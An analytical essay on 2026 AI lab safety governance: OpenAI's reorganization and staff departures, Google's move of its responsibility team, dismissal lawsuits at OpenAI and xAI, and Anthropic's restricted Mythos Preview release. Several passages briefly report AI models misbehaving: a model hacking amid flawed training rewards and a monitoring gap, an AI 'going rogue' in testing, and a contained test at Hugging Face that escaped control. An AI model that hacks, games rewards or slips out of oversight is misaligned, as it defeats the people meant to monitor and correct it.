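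The July breach crossed these boundaries. The cybersecurity leader would have had an interest in it because it involved hacking, but it also involved flawed training rewards and a gap in monitoring. A cybersecurity specialist could have measured the model's hacking ability perfectly without asking about either. Under the new arrangement, Jain or the Safety Advisory Group would have to connect these problems, relying on what the specialists tell them.

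Capacity seems less affected, because nobody appears to have lost their job. Constantin reported that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it goes public. This could be harmless, although investors may also prefer a company where fewer people can slow a launch.

OpenAI's next decisions don't suggest that review had stopped working. After the change, the company paused training in August and halted a rollout in September. Talk 1200's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) also mentions a release that OpenAI delayed over safety concerns. These are among the strictest steps the company is known to have taken.

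However, they came just after a breach that embarrassed OpenAI, when its leaders had every reason to listen to safety staff. The reorganization could have helped, hurt or made no difference. A launch in a year would be a better test, particularly if a specialist objects to it just after a competitor releases something similar.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led transparency work on its safety team. He was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On October 3, *The Atlantic* published his essay explaining why he had left. He wrote that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care.

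Robinson's main argument is that OpenAI's way of learning makes failures inevitable, and that the stakes grow as its models become more capable. The company "has thrived by trial and error," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He called his former colleagues smart and hardworking, so he wasn't blaming individual carelessness. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken."

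A simple calculation shows how a company could get better at avoiding failures and still become more dangerous:

*expected harm = launches × chance of failure at each launch × harm from each failure*

Suppose a lab makes 12 launches, each with a 5% chance of a failure that does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $6 million. The lab learns from its mistakes and halves the chance of failure to 2.5%, but its models are now so capable that a failure does $100 million of damage. Another 12 launches have an expected harm of $30 million, five times as much. To keep the harm at $6 million, the lab would have to cut the chance of failure to 0.5%.

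The figures are invented, and the argument depends on whether lessons from each launch reduce failures faster than the stakes rise. If they did, trial and error would keep working, but Robinson evidently thinks they don't.

A former OpenAI employee wants labs to operate more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" for each frontier release, as Jackson Chen (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Redundancy means having several safeguards, so that one can fail without causing an accident. Three checks that each miss one dangerous fault in ten would together miss one in 1,000 if they fail independently.

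Safeguards at an AI lab may not be independent, because one mistake can defeat several of them. For example, if three checks miss about 21 faults in 1,000, 20 of those might get through because the staff running the checks share a mistaken belief about what the model can do. OpenAI made this kind of mistake before the Hugging Face breach, when it didn't monitor a model because it had underestimated it. A second monitoring system would not have helped if OpenAI had used the same estimate to decide which models to cover. At least one check should therefore be run by people who make their own estimate, such as outside testers.

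OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, which doesn't address the argument about trial and error. It had made a better case in July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A limited group inside the company had been using a model trained for long tasks, and it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring that covers the whole of a task, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. The company said the experience had reinforced the value of "iterative deployment," its term for releasing systems gradually and learning from how people use them.

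This is a serious objection to the nuclear comparison. Engineers understand fairly well how reactors fail, and reactor designs change slowly. But a lab may release a new kind of model every few months, and planning cannot prevent a failure that nobody has imagined.

But the example also supports part of Robinson's case. OpenAI learned without much harm because the model had few users and the company could withdraw it. It learned most of what it did before any public launch, which is presumably when Robinson would want it to learn. Trial and error is much harder to defend when the company can lose control of the trial, as happened at Hugging Face, where OpenAI thought it was running a contained test.

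Robinson's complaint about sprinting is mostly about capacity, and he attributes the problem more to culture than to missing rules. Still, a rule requiring a minimum number of weeks between the final version of a model and its launch could help. If OpenAI adopted one and published the dates, outsiders could see whether reviewers were getting more time or less. At present they rely mostly on the judgment of people like Robinson, who saw a dozen launches from a good position but is only one former employee.

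### Google moves its responsibility team

Google DeepMind changed leaders on August 5, 2026. Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over and be responsible for Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app. "We have to accelerate all this work," Pichai told staff. The announcement doesn't mention the lab's responsibility team.

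Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving this team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September. The team would join global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Darth Sahara (2026) wrote in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on the Russian technology site iXBT.com, that the team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

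Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions fears about access.

A team that checks whether a model could help make a nerve agent needs access to the model before release and help from the engineers who trained it. Google made this point when it moved its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind in 2024. The 2026 move puts reviewers further away. Google could make up for some of the lost contact by giving the team a written right to test every new model and a fixed amount of time to do it.

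Moving to global affairs might make the team more independent in one respect. If it had stayed in DeepMind, it would have been part of an organization run by the executive responsible for getting Gemini to users. Global affairs doesn't build models, so its managers have less reason to care about a particular launch date.

But Google's global affairs staff have their own interests, because they have to persuade governments that the company can be trusted with powerful AI, and a report on how Gemini might be misused makes that harder. They may be more tempted to soften a review's findings than to rush it. At Meta, researchers accused the company's lawyers, who also worked outside the product groups, of this kind of interference.

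Officials who enforce the new AI laws will have technical questions. Putting risk specialists in the same division as the people who answer those questions might produce better answers. But better answers would not be worth it if the specialists spent their time preparing for meetings with regulators instead of testing models.

It's hard to say whether the move changed anyone's authority. Google's framework doesn't specify which body makes some of its decisions, so outsiders don't know whether the responsibility team had any decision-making authority before the move.

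Google kept releasing models after the move, and Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was its fourth in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Assessing each model from scratch at that pace would strain any team, but Google's framework allows it to rely on an earlier assessment when a new version hasn't improved materially. The number of releases therefore can't show whether reviewers had enough time. Model cards published after September might indicate a shortage of time if they described fewer tests or appeared later than before. Lateness alone would be weak evidence, because Google was late with the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro well before this reorganization.

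### Dismissals at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said in their first interview that the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*). This is one side of an employment dispute. If they're right, the dismissals would weaken outside review as well as internal review, because outside auditors often need employees who will explain what the auditors are looking at.

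Devin Kim makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Kim worked on post-training, the stage at which engineers shape how a trained model behaves. He says he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders that its chatbot, Grok, lacked adequate safeguards. He feared that it could discriminate against users or spread information about weapons of mass destruction. According to his complaint, xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders.

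*Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Kim mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, not Musk. He accuses Ba of opposing safety measures and retaliating against employees who wanted them. Kim is seeking damages and a declaration that xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, broke California labor law. Neither company had publicly responded by June 11, 2026, when the article appeared.

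No court had ruled on the allegations at that point. The timing of Kim's dismissal suggests a link to the presentation, but xAI may have decided to fire him before the presentation was scheduled, or for an unrelated reason. Internal messages from those weeks could help settle this. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so he has a professional interest in the subject, but his account of the dates can still be checked.

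If Kim's account is accurate, the case concerns information as much as authority. He was on a team building the model and could presumably fix some problems himself. He had to convince senior people to address the rest, and the company removed him before he could present his findings to them.

His complaint is also the only one of these accounts to claim an effect on the product. He argues that some of the risks he identified later appeared in public, when Grok came under scrutiny for controversial answers. That would be strong evidence if he had predicted particular failures in writing. A general warning about discrimination is weaker evidence, because almost any widely used chatbot will eventually say something discriminatory.

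### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview

Labs were still holding back some models in 2026. In April, Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. The company instead gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic therefore had a reasonable basis for caution, even if some of the excitement about the model went too far.

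The restriction kept this level of ability from the public only briefly. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders had about two months before the release to start repairing their software. This is close to what a reviewer with a veto could hope for, since the company could still sell a powerful model and most users only had to wait.

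Anthropic had some commercial reasons to withhold the model. Holding a model back because it is too good at hacking is excellent advertising, and organizations that tried it early might become customers. But this advertising was expensive, because Anthropic gave up two months of general sales in a very competitive market.

The decision is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders were willing to do than of how much power its reviewers had. Executives may have wanted the restriction from the start, in which case nobody had to overrule them. Google's refusal to release its Imagen model to the public is limited as evidence for the same reason.

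Anthropic also seems to have limited the release of Mythos Preview without a threshold that required it to. Cyberattacks aren't among the main risks in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but reviewers were apparently able to treat them as a reason to limit the release. That is encouraging for products that don't fit existing rules. But if Anthropic had preferred to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, its staff might have had no rule to cite against it.
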